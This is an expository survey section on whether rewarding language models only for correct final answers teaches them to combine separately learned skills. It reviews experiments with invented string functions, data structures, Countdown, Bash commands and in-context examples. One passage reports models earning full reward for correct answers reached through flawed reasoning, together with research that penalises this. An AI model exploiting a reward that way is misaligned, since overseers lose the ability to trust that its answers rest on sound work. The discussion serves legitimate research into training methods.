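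## Does rewarding correct final answers teach a model to combine skills?

Lake and Baroni's metalearning scored only the network's answers, and the choice of problems pushed it to combine what it had learned. Rewarding correct final answers applies a similar idea to language models, which can write out their own steps before they answer. In controlled experiments, this training has taught models to combine skills they had learned separately, sometimes where fine-tuning on correct solutions had failed. The results depend heavily on which problems the model practises, and researchers disagree about whether the model gains a new ability or only uses an old one more reliably.

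### How a reward for the answer changes the steps

Most of the experiments below use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) or a close variant. The model writes several traces for the same problem, and GRPO gives each trace a weight

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ,

where r_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If two of eight traces are right, each of those two gets a weight of about 1.7 and becomes more probable, while each of the other six gets about −0.6 and becomes less probable.

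All the tokens in a trace share its weight, so training discourages a correct addition if the trace goes wrong later and encourages unnecessary steps if the trace reaches the right answer. Researchers call the difficulty of working out which steps mattered the credit assignment problem. *InT* (2026) points out that this difficulty is greater on hard problems, where most traces are wrong.

Rewarding only the final answer still changes the steps, because some ways of working succeed more often than others. Suppose a model works out g first in 20% of its attempts at f(g(5)), and 60% of those attempts are right, compared with 5% of the others. Then 12% of all attempts start with g and are right, and another 4% are right without starting with g. Attempts that start with g make up a fifth of all attempts but three quarters of the successful ones. Training therefore makes the model more likely to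 write "g(5) is 10", even though nobody has checked that step.

### Twenty-five invented functions

Yuan and colleagues tested whether this process can teach a model to combine functions. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string, for example by removing its vowels or rotating its letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. In the first stage, Llama 3.1 saw a function's definition and wrote out solutions. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions and fine-tuned the model on the remaining text, so that it had to remember what each name meant.

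In the second stage, they trained the model by reinforcement learning on some of the functions, rewarding it only for the correct final string. They then tested it on combinations of the other functions, which it had learned individually in the first stage but never practised in the second.

Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on those functions to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and close to zero on longer chains. When the training problems included pairs, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports this difference between practising single skills and practising composed tasks. The chains of three and four test length as well as new combinations, and Park and colleagues criticise mixing the two.

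The model's errors also changed. The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the answers to problems with three functions. Before reinforcement learning, the model ignored the combination in more than half of its answers, for example by applying only one function. After training on pairs, it never did this. It solved 28% of these problems, and 55% of its answers failed because it applied a single function wrongly. A model that got each function right 90% of the time would complete all three 73% of the time, so functions seem to be harder inside a chain. One possible reason is that later functions receive longer and stranger strings than the model saw in the first stage.

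The gain also transferred to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on the basic skills of both tasks, it solved about 17% of Countdown problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including pairs of string functions raised it to 35%, although the model had no reinforcement learning on Countdown. With four numbers, it solved only about 6%. A model that was trained on pairs of string functions but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

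### Why did fine-tuning on the same problems fail?

Yuan and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, a form of next-token training. The model attempts the same two-function problems, and the researchers fine-tune it on its correct attempts, then repeat the process with the new model. Rejection fine-tuning improved accuracy on chains of three functions by less than one percentage point.

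Both methods judge an attempt by its final answer, so outcome scoring alone cannot explain the difference. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), which compares a similar pair of methods, notes that reinforcement learning uses failed attempts as well as successful ones, while rejection fine-tuning discards the failures. This could matter here because some of the functions leave many strings unchanged. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, so an attempt that ignores it still gives the right answer for "nar". Rejection fine-tuning would train the model to reproduce that attempt, and would never penalise it for ignoring the function on "tihess", where the answer would be wrong. Yuan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two methods also used different learning rates.

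The length of the practice problems may explain the conflicting result in *Select and Improve*, where outcome reward helped only after fine-tuning on some combined problems. Its small model practised chains of three to five arithmetic problems, while Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could already sometimes solve. A model that has never seen a chain may almost never solve one with three parts, so it would almost never be rewarded.

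### New skills, or old ones in a better order?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that rewarding correct final answers makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but doesn't give them new ones. They mainly measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. On mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

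Yue and colleagues also checked by hand whether the original models reached correct answers only by chance. Among the hardest school mathematics questions that the original model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one attempt with valid reasoning. Similarly, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that rewarding correct final answers changes which outputs a model is likely to produce but barely changes its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

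Yuan and colleagues reply that such tests mostly contain problems the original model can already solve, so training provides little incentive to learn anything new. On their own easy problems, which used one or two functions, the gap between the trained and original models shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On problems that chained five functions, the gap grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024.

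A gap that still grows at 1,024 attempts doesn't prove that the original model could never find the solution, but it does mean that finding it would take a very large number of attempts. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 1% per attempt. The gap between the original and trained models' chances of solving it at least once is 0.9 points with one attempt, 54 with 100 and 37 with 1,000, and it disappears by 10,000. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a genuine expansion as solving a problem that the original model would not solve even with unlimited attempts. Hardly any training could meet this definition because, as both Yue and Yuan acknowledge, random sampling eventually produces almost any text.

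The original evidence has also weakened. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) tested nine public models at the usual limits on answer length. It required statistical evidence of a crossover, meaning that the trained model was ahead at some number of attempts and behind at a larger number. Only one model narrowly passed, and none did after correcting for the number of tests. Length limits were part of the problem, since original models tend to ramble. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one original model ran out of space in 31% of its attempts and its trained version in 12%, which can hide a crossover or create one.

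On 1,060 new competition problems, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, two models with 1.5 billion parameters did fall behind their original, somewhere between 11 and about 60 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss. Yang also trained a small model himself with four versions of outcome reward. All four versions fell behind the original at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while the model trained with supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout.

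These losses came from the 2 to 3% of problems on which training had led the model to settle on a single wrong answer. Giving it up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from usually didn't help. On average, the model improved on hard problems. Before training, one model solved each of two problems from a 2024 competition in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

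For agents, which work through many steps with tools, *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained model did better with two attempts than the original with sixteen. Its researchers count this as evidence of new ability, but sixteen attempts may be too few to tell, since in the other studies the original model mostly overtakes the trained one only after more attempts than that.

Much of the dispute is about wording. If a model applies two functions in the right order once in a thousand attempts, training that makes it do so reliably both re-ranks its outputs and gives it a skill it could not use before. Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the improvement carried over to combinations left out of training, which pass@k on ordinary benchmarks does not measure.

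### Outcome reward on the standard tests

Fu and Liu studied outcome reward on established tests of composition. They took the fine-tuned models whose scores were given earlier and trained them further with GRPO, using eight attempts per input. They fine-tuned first because reinforcement learning from scratch was unstable. One version of the reward gave 1 for an exactly correct output and 0 for anything else. Another gave partial credit for including the right parts and for having the right structure.

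The table shows how many percentage points the all-or-nothing reward added. In GeoQuery, which the earlier comparison left out, a model translates questions about geography into database queries.

| Test | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer sequences | +6.6 | +4.3 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | +2.5 | +1.1 |
| COGS | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| GeoQuery, new question templates | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | +2.7 | +3.9 |
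| CFQ, average of the hardest splits | +2.0 | +1.8 |

Every score rose, but most gains were small, and Fu and Liu report averages of three runs without the spread between them. The reward with partial credit did about as well overall as the one without. Its clearest advantage was on long SCAN sequences, where Llama gained 11.6 points with it and 6.6 without it, though Qwen gained slightly less with it.

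These gains seem to come almost entirely from re-ranking, meaning that reinforcement learning made the model more likely to give the right answer first on commands it could already solve in ten attempts. On the long SCAN commands, the fine-tuned Llama model got 11% right with one attempt and 24% with ten. After training with the all-or-nothing reward, it got 19% right with one attempt and still 24% with ten. Fine-tuning alone seems to have favoured familiar phrases. On CFQ and GeoQuery, the fine-tuned models' wrong answers contained more three-word fragments common in the training data than their wrong answers after reinforcement learning.

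Fu and Liu's models write no reasoning trace, so the reward has no intermediate steps to change. This probably helps explain why their results differ from those of Yuan and colleagues. Training the same models on SCAN with and without a reasoning trace would test this explanation.

### Separating skills from routing

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why sampling helps when a model writes out its steps. It divides a trace into two kinds of module. A skill is a local operation, such as reversing a string. A routing mechanism determines which earlier results an operation receives. In f₇(f₁₁(x), f₃(x)), f₇ needs two results, while in f₇(f₁₁(x)) it needs only one. A model that can compute all three functions can still fail on the first expression by passing the wrong string to f₇.

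Supervised fine-tuning usually shows one worked solution per problem. Suppose every solution to an equation like 2(x + 3) = 14 begins by expanding it to 2x + 6 = 14. Dividing first to get x + 3 = 7 is also valid, but a learner that never sees this cannot tell whether expanding is optional or required. Kong and colleagues prove this in general: if the training data contains only some of the valid traces, it looks the same whether or not the others exist. The learner therefore cannot separate skills from routing, because each skill always appears in the same context.

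When the model samples its own attempts, the surroundings vary, and the reward shows which variations work. Let p be the share of attempts that make a particular choice, and Δ the amount by which that choice raises the chance of success. The share of successful attempts that make the choice is then higher than p by

p(1 − p)Δ / P(success).

In the example with f(g(5)), the formula gives 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.55 / 0.16 = 0.55, which is the rise from 20% to 75%. It gives zero if the model never makes the choice, always makes it, or if the choice makes no difference to the result.

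This argument explains why reward can separate the modules. It doesn't explain why reinforcement learning works better than rejection fine-tuning, because the formula describes the successful attempts, and rejection fine-tuning trains on exactly those.

To test the theory, Kong and colleagues used 24 of Yuan's string functions and added ten routing mechanisms. They fine-tuned a model on correct traces that combined three steps, then gave it 300 training steps of reinforcement learning on either single modules or three-step combinations. They tested it on four-step combinations it had not seen.

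| Training | Accuracy on unseen four-step combinations |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 4.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on single modules | 14.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on three-step combinations | 42.6% |

The two reinforcement-learning runs started from the same model and used the same reward and number of steps, so the difference of about 28 points comes from the choice of problems. The model had already seen worked solutions during fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show that outcome reward is enough by itself, but it suggests that the model learned the parts from the combinations. In a related experiment where both stages used only three-step combinations, the model with reinforcement learning was 44 points better at applying a single function than the model with fine-tuning alone.

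Reinforcement learning helped most on new combinations. In another run, it raised accuracy from 83% to 98% on three-step combinations from the training data, and from 22% to 55% on unseen ones. When the fine-tuning data left out four of the functions, final accuracy on unseen combinations was only 36%, even though reinforcement learning included those four.

Kong and colleagues also varied the overlap between the combinations in the two stages. This made little difference on familiar combinations. On unseen ones, the models did best when the stages shared no combinations and worst when reinforcement learning practised only combinations that fine-tuning had already covered. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning should cover every module and reinforcement learning should explore new combinations. They argue that less overlap makes the model explore beyond the solutions it has copied. Coverage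 may also contribute, since two sets with nothing in common contain more different combinations than two overlapping sets of the same sizes. Holding the total number of different combinations constant could separate the two effects.

### Which combinations come first?

Depth is a crude measure of difficulty, since problems with the same number of operations can have different structures. Park and colleagues examined this in the number game Countdown, where a player given the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 2 and the target 16, for example, can write 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They represent each solution as a tree and treat solutions that differ only in the order of additions or multiplications as the same pattern.

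Park and colleagues also corrected a bias in how these puzzles are usually generated. Random generation can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A/(B − C/D) in only one, so ordinary training sets contain far more easy puzzles. They chose the pattern first and then the numbers, so that all patterns were about equally common.

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models on puzzles with three and four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the models solved nearly all of the new puzzles of these sizes, 68 to 75% of those with five numbers and 41 to 45% of those with six. To test whether the models could learn new combinations without making the puzzles longer, the researchers removed the pattern A/B + C from training, along with every four-number pattern built on it. The smallest model still learned to use these patterns, starting with the three-number one. Before training, it could already write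 expressions of this form, but it very rarely did so for the right puzzles, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training, because it could not tell when the pattern fit.

The models first learned balanced expressions, in which both sides of the final operation require the same amount of work. They remained unreliable on expressions with most of the work on the right. The table shows how often the models were correct when they used each kind of expression with division as the final operation.

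| Shape | Example | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (A + B)/(C − D) | 88% | 91% |
| Most work on the left | (A × B − C)/D | 77% | 83% |
| Most work on the right | A/(B − C/D) | 61% | 80% |

Park and colleagues attribute this to the order in which a model writes an expression. To produce A/(B − C/D), it must commit to "A divided by" before it has written the complicated part. Supervised fine-tuning produced a different order of learning, so the learning order doesn't depend only on the puzzles. The problem seems to shrink as models get larger. When the last operation was subtraction, the largest model did slightly better with the complicated part on the right (86%) than on the left (84%).

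The researchers looked for the same pattern in a system that writes formal mathematical proofs. Among the proofs in its fine-tuning data that split into two subtasks, 35% had most of the work in the second, compared with 29% of the proofs it wrote after reinforcement learning. This is only suggestive, because the researchers had no copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and used the fine-tuning data in its place.

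### Problems the model never solves

If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are equal, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is likely for problems with many steps. If a model gets each step right half the time, then with 16 attempts it has about a 40% chance of solving a five-step problem at least once, but less than a 2% chance of solving a ten-step one. Even a few lucky successes may not help much. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), a theoretical analysis, predicts a long period with almost no reward, during which most of the signal comes from wrong reasoning that happens to end in the right answer, followed by a sudden rise in reward.

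Easier problems can provide the first successes. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that a model may have all the skills a problem needs without ever producing a complete solution, so it may still be able to learn a problem it fails. The results of Yuan and colleagues fit this view, since practice on pairs improved the model's performance on chains of three and four, which it had almost never solved. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks on which a model makes no progress when rewarded only for passing every test. Training gets started if the model briefly receives partial credit for each test its program passes before the strict reward returns. Partial credit still scores results rather than reasoning. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gives slight help on selected problems so that some attempts succeed.

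### Right answers reached wrongly

Rewarding only final answers also gives a lucky correct answer as much credit as one reached by sound reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) gives the example of a model comparing the forces between two pairs of magnets. The model misreads one pair as attracting when the magnets repel, but it still picks the correct option and would receive the full reward.

*FAPO* (2025) found that, before reinforcement learning, 20 to 40% of various models' correct answers came with flawed reasoning. These answers helped early in training, when the model had few better ones to learn from, but later held it back. Penalising them slowed progress at first but gave better results in the end. Their share also fell without the penalty, so rewarding correct final answers removes some of them on its own.

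Rewarding correct final answers does not always teach a model to combine skills. In experiments with models that answer questions about images, *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that this reward raised accuracy but not the share of questions the model answered correctly with reasoning that supported the answer. That share was 47.4% with this reward and 54.7% when the reward also ranked the reasoning behind correct answers.

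*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a similar gain from scoring the reasoning against a list of criteria. Cases in which a model reached the right answer without a valid derivation fell from 175 to 50. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), rewarding only the final answer made models worse at abductive reasoning, which means inferring an explanation from observations. Basing 20% of the reward on how well the reasoning trace matched a reference solution restored their performance.

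## Must training contain whole tasks, or are the parts enough?

When Yuan and colleagues rewarded their model for single string functions, it barely improved on chains of them, but practice on pairs helped a lot. In September 2026, Yu He, Yingxi Li and colleagues tested this difference more systematically in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They always rewarded only the final answer, and varied whether the practice problems used one skill or several in a row. If the parts were enough, training would take much less work, because single-skill problems are easier to write and check, and nobody can write a problem for every possible combination.

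### Practising single operations or whole sequences

The skills are operations on data structures, the ways programs arrange the information they store. The researchers used five: arrays, search trees, heaps, hash maps and Bloom filters. In a single-skill task the model applies one operation, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the array [1, 2, 3]. Positions count from 0, so the result is [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might follow this insertion by deleting the number at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

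One copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained on single operations and another on sequences of operations, both with GRPO for 30 steps. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems went up to 30. Length means the size of the data structure, and for sequences it also sets the number of operations.

The simplest sequences repeat one skill, insertion. Training on single insertions made the model better at them but improved it only marginally on sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The next level mixes insertions with deletions, so the model has to switch between skills. Here training on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences, and the model trained on sequences did about as well on single operations as the model trained only on those. Two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

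At the hardest level, branches merge. The model must build a segment tree, which repeatedly splits a list of numbers in half, summarises each piece, and merges the summaries. Each summary includes the largest sum of a run of neighbouring numbers in the piece. In the list 2, −1, 3, −4, this is 2 for the left half, 3 for the right half, and 4 for the whole list, from the run 2, −1, 3. Because that run crosses the middle, the model has to add the best sum at the end of the left half (1) to the best sum at the start of the right half (3), and it may have worked out one of those sums many lines earlier. All the models, including the untrained one, were nearly perfect at the single operations. But the accuracy of the model trained only on those operations fell quickly to almost zero on whole trees. Training on whole trees helped a lot, though accuracy still dropped sharply as the lists grew.

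One objection is that the second model practised each skill more often. Both models trained for the same number of steps, but a sequence contains five to ten operations. This could account for some of the gap on the easier levels, but not the gap on segment trees, where the model had already learned the parts.

The model that practised sequences also had an easier test, since only the length of the sequences was new to it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that practising the parts is not enough, but weaker evidence that practising combinations carries over to new kinds of combination. Kong and colleagues tested unseen combinations and found the same asymmetry. They also removed eight functions from the reinforcement-learning problems. Putting them back in single-function problems did not restore accuracy on longer chains, but putting them back in problems that combined them with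 other functions largely did.

Composed practice does not teach skills that the practice problems don't require. After training on ordinary search trees, the model improved only modestly on a two-dimensional version that requires a new way of splitting points. It also improved only a little on a familiar task disguised as a story about patients booking appointments. Training directly on the two-dimensional version helped much more.

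### Do correct worked steps help?

Yu He and colleagues also compared outcome reward with supervised fine-tuning on mixed insertions and deletions. For the fine-tuning data, they wrote reasoning templates and had a program fill in the values, so every trace showed the correct state of the data structure after each operation. The fine-tuned model did well on lengths like those in training but much worse on longer ones, where the model trained with outcome reward held up better. Supervising every step with correct traces therefore did not teach the model a rule that extends to longer sequences, though traces from more varied templates might have worked better.

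In preliminary tests, requiring the model to output its intermediate results in a fixed form that a program could read consistently lowered accuracy. Requiring the final answer in JSON, a strict data format, lowered it too. The researchers suspect that the fixed form disrupts the way models notice and correct their own mistakes. These tests are about formatting and do not show what would happen if training rewarded correct intermediate results.

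### From single errors to failed sequences

The same study explains the asymmetry with a bound on how often a model fails. Call a combination of an operation and its input a situation, for example "delete 2 from this tree". Let q(c) be the share of single-skill training problems that present situation c, and e(c) the model's error rate there. The model's average error on single skills is then

ε = Σ_c q(c) e(c).

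In a sequence of T steps, let μ_t(c) be the probability that a model with no mistakes so far faces situation c at step t. A sequence can only fail if the model makes a first mistake somewhere, so the probability of failure is at most

Σ_c [μ₁(c) + … + μ_T(c)] e(c).

The two sums differ only in how they weight each situation. If C is the largest ratio between the weights,

C = max_c [μ₁(c) + … + μ_T(c)] / q(c),

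then

P(failure) ≤ C × ε.

C, which the researchers call the coverage factor, can't be smaller than T. The weights in the sequence add up to T, because the model faces one situation at each step, while the weights in the single-skill training add up to 1. So for at least one situation, the ratio of the two weights must be T or more. A model with an error rate of 1% can therefore fail on up to 30% of 30-step sequences, even if the training covers the situations perfectly. If the errors were independent, it would fail on about 26%, since 0.99³⁰ is about 0.74.

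The errors may not be independent, and the failure rate can then be much higher than 26%. Suppose a model must insert the numbers 1 to 30 into a list in order, and it gets every insertion right except the last. Its error rate is 3.3% on a test that weights the 30 insertions equally, but it fails every time it has to do the whole sequence.

Poor coverage raises C further. Suppose deletions from a lopsided tree make up 1% of the single-skill problems but occur three times in a typical sequence, so that C is at least 300. A model could get all of these deletions wrong and still score 99% on single skills, but it would fail nearly every sequence.

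On tasks whose branches merge, the bound may guarantee nothing. When a model builds a segment tree, both halves of the list may be ready for the next step, and the model has to choose which one to work on. Single-skill problems never include this choice, so q(c) is zero, C has no finite value, and a model could score perfectly on single skills yet fail the whole task every time. A milder problem is that single-skill practice may rarely include merges whose inputs come from two long branches.

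The bound in the other direction, from whole sequences to single steps, has no factor of T. If a mistake at the first step always ruins the answer, the error rate on first steps can't exceed the error rate on whole sequences. A model that fails on 5% of sequences therefore gets at most 5% of first steps wrong. The assumption that mistakes are fatal is doubtful for models that write out their reasoning and sometimes correct it. The argument also covers only the kinds of input that a first step can have.

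The bound also assumes that a model performs an operation equally well alone and inside a longer task. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Its experiments stored each new skill in a small block of learned parameters added to a language model. The skills in a pair each worked alone, and they worked when the model applied them in two separate calls, but they failed when it had to apply both in one call. Further training could repair a combination but sometimes damaged the original skill. Extra practice on the original tasks reduced the damage.

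### Maths problems, tools and robots

The data-structure tasks are artificial, but a similar question arises with ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs a number from the first. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's average score across six mathematics and science benchmarks for each set of practice problems.

| Practice problems | Average score |
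|---|---|
| The original problems, one at a time | 28.1% |
| Two problems side by side, unconnected | 24.8% |
| Two connected problems, with the first answer supplied | 28.0% |
| Two connected problems | 30.3% |

Giving the model two problems at once helped only when it had to work out the first answer and use it in the second. The gain is small here but larger for a 30-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 29.2% to 40.7%. The smaller model solved 69% of connected triples after practising connected pairs and 40% after practising single problems, though neither training set contained triples.

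Part of the benefit may come from the connected problems being harder. After some training, the model solved about three quarters of the original problems in all eight of its attempts, and such problems give no training signal. Connecting two easy problems makes a harder one that the model can still learn from. The asymmetry is also weaker here than with data structures. In a separate check on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on ordinary problems raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on connected pairs and by 2.3 points on single problems.

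Yu He and colleagues ran a small pilot on tool use, in which a model translates a user's request into function calls. Training on requests that need one call did not prepare the model well for requests that need several, but training on requests that need several prepared it for both. The calls in these requests do not depend on one another, as when a user asks for the weather in several cities, so the failure cannot come from passing results between steps. The model may have learned to stop after one call.

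Robots show a similar gap. *ATOM-Bench* (2026) tested robots on handling objects. The control model Pi0.5 scored 83.3% on single skills with one robot arm but completed only 15.8% of unseen tasks that combined them. Robots often finished some of the intermediate steps, and the paper concludes that weak single skills only partly explain the failures.

A model can sometimes combine skills after training on only the parts. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025), a model fine-tuned on worked solutions to single string tasks solved 82.3% of new problems that combined three of them. Writing the solutions in a format designed to be joined together raised this to 86.7%. These combinations are short, so errors have few steps in which to accumulate. The improvement suggests that the form of the single-skill solutions matters as well as their content.

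### Whole tasks made from the model's own answers

If training needs whole tasks, somebody has to provide the answers. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, tested whether a model that knows only the parts can supply them itself. (One of the researchers is Brenden Lake, who also co-wrote the SCAN study.)

In one of their tasks, a small transformer finds a route through a grid. It first learns grids with a single room. The researchers then join two rooms with a corridor, the network solves each room separately, and a fixed program connects the two routes with the moves through the corridor. The network trains on the whole grid with this combined route as the answer, along with some one-room grids so that it doesn't forget them. In the next round, the improved network provides routes for larger grids. After 12 rounds, it solved 80.9% of grids with 2 to 13 rooms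 on average, in one attempt and without help in dividing them up. When the network instead trained on its own routes for whole grids, it never learned to solve grids with more than one room.

Nobody gives the network a correct answer to a whole task, but the researchers do provide the way to split it and the rule for combining the answers. Each of these ingredients can fail. The share of wrong labels, meaning wrong training answers, is at most

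ρ ≤ ε + ξ,

where ε is the share of problems with at least one wrong part, and ξ is the share that the rule gets wrong even when all the parts are right. With ten parts that are each right 90% of the time, a valid rule may produce anything from 0 to 90% correct labels, depending on whether the errors fall on the same problems.

On the grids, the result depended heavily on the accuracy of the parts. After 12 rounds, a network that began at 99.4% on single rooms reached the 80.9% just mentioned, while one that began at 79.9% reached 19.4%. In the weaker network's first round, 21% of the single-room routes were wrong, which made 38% of the two-room labels wrong. By the last round, 77% of its labels for 13 rooms were wrong.

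The rule for combining answers can also be wrong. In the addition task, the network adds blocks of digits separately and writes the sums next to each other. For 1133 + 2244, the blocks give 33 and 77, and 3377 is correct. For 1160 + 2245, they give 33 and 105, so the label is 33105 instead of 3405 because the rule ignores the carry between blocks. With these wrong labels in the training set, the network averaged 33.5% on sums of 8 to 23 digits. When the researchers discarded every problem with a carry between blocks, it averaged 93.7%.

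The filtered network also solved sums of the kind the filter had removed. When the test sums are split into blocks of three to seven digits, only about 23% have no carry across a join, so the network must have solved many sums with such a carry to score 93.7%. It had been trained on carries inside blocks and could apply them at other positions, so it went beyond its training labels.

On the third task, finding the longest run of one repeated digit, the network did not go beyond its labels in this way. The rule joins two strings and keeps the longer of their two runs. But if 01111 is followed by 11200, the joined string contains six 1s in a row, and the rule gives four. Discarding such cases removes the wrong labels, but it also leaves the network without labels for runs longer than those in its starting data. The network averaged 97.6% accuracy on strings of 11 to 83 digits, where very long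 runs are rare. When a run across the join was at least three digits longer than the longest run in either half, accuracy was close to zero. Further rounds can't fix this, because the rule can only return an answer that the network has already given. A segment tree avoids the problem by also recording the runs at both ends of each piece.

Shin and colleagues then taught 119 text-processing commands for Bash, a language for controlling computers, to a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters. Before training on combinations, the model answered about 70% of multi-step instructions with a single command. It then trained for three rounds on sequences of two, three and four commands, with labels made by joining its own answers to the individual steps. Afterwards it solved 88% of new sequences of two to six commands.

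The researchers had trained the model on 30 of the commands only individually, never in combinations. Accuracy was 73% on sequences with one of these commands and 46% on sequences made entirely of them. The model had learned something general about joining commands, but it combined a command best if its training had included that command in combinations, as expected from the need for connected coverage.

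An alternative is to skip the extra training and split the task for the model at test time. The table compares the two approaches.

| Task | Starting model, whole task | Starting model, task split for it | After self-training, whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grids, 2–13 rooms | 0.0% | 88.6% | 80.9% |
| Addition, 8–23 digits | 0.0% | 23.2% | 93.7% |
| Longest run, 11–83 digits | 59.8% | 87.9% | 97.6% |
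| Bash, 2–6 commands | 5.2% | 94.9% | 88.1% |

On the grids and the Bash tasks, the starting model could already do nearly everything required except organise the work, and splitting the task for it worked slightly better than training it on whole tasks. On addition and longest runs, the rule for combining answers sometimes fails, and the trained model did better because it could solve those cases. Splitting also requires someone to know the right way to divide each new problem.

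### Warming up for reinforcement learning

Labels made this way can be useful even when many are wrong. Shin and colleagues applied them to chains of four string functions like those Yuan and colleagues used. Their network had learned the functions individually and in pairs. Direct reinforcement learning on the chains of four stayed below 3% accuracy, even with twice as much generated text, because the network almost never found a right answer to reward. After a short round of fine-tuning on 512 problems it had labeled itself, the network reached about 40% accuracy, or 48% in an easier version where every function preserves the string's length. Reinforcement learning then raised these scores to about 50% and 62%.

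On chains of five functions, direct reinforcement learning never produced a correct answer. The warm-up brought the network to 11.5% accuracy, even though 23% of the labels were wrong, and reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 19.2%. The warm-up helped less where the model could already earn some reward. On Python programs that combine three functions, the warmed-up model reached 55.6% with half the budget, while direct reinforcement learning needed the whole budget to reach 54.3%.

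The string labels contain the result of every function in the chain, so the warm-up is a form of step supervision that uses steps the network itself generated. The improvement may therefore come from seeing whole tasks, from the scored steps, or from both. Direct reinforcement learning might also have done better if it had started with shorter chains.

*h1* (2025) supports this last possibility with a proof about a simplified model of long tasks. In that model, starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them takes fewer examples than training on the full length from the start, by a factor that grows exponentially with the task's length. This curriculum is also provably equivalent to rewarding every step of the long task. If this holds for real models, a good sequence of practice problems could replace a reward for each reasoning step.

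### Parts and whole tasks in the prompt

Language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether examples of the parts help a model with a combination. The tasks use invented symbols for simple operations on words. In one task, an asterisk before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap the words". With both symbols, "Rich Humble" becomes "Proud Poor". The prompt contains examples of each operation alone and a few of both together, and the model must then solve a new combined case.

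The researchers tested 12 open models on nine such tasks. More examples of the combination improved accuracy, but more examples of the single operations usually lowered it. For one 13-billion-parameter model, average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples of each operation rose from 2 to 30. When the models were wrong, they had often applied only one of the two operations, and this happened more often when the prompt contained more examples of that operation. The models seemed to match the new case to whichever examples had similar symbols, without treating the single operations as steps of the combined one.

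Adding the intermediate result to the combined examples did not reliably solve this. The models wrote two steps but sometimes applied the wrong operation in the second. Given "Grow Respect" with both symbols, one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as the first step. It should then have only swapped the words, but it applied both operations again and answered "Respect Grow".

Liu and colleagues got better results by labelling the steps. They rewrote every example as three lines, with the input as step 1, the opposites as step 2 and the swapped words as step 3. Examples of a single operation used the same layout, with question marks in place of the missing line. With 30 examples of each operation and two of the combination, average accuracy over the 12 models was 64% without intermediate results, 67% with them and 73% with labelled steps. Labelled steps gave the best score for 10 of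 the 12 models.

Their theoretical analysis supports the same conclusion. Suppose there are 100 possible operations and a task uses ten of them in a row. A learner that treats the whole task as one unit needs about 490 examples to be 95% sure of getting at least 90% of new cases right. If it knows which step each example belongs to, about 100 examples per step are enough to identify all ten operations, as long as any two operations differ on at least 10% of inputs.

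The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier and did not include the strongest ones available at the time. The difficulty may already be shrinking. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, improved from 77% to 92% with plain intermediate results, and labelling the steps brought no further improvement.

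## What does this mean for the robustness of learned systems?

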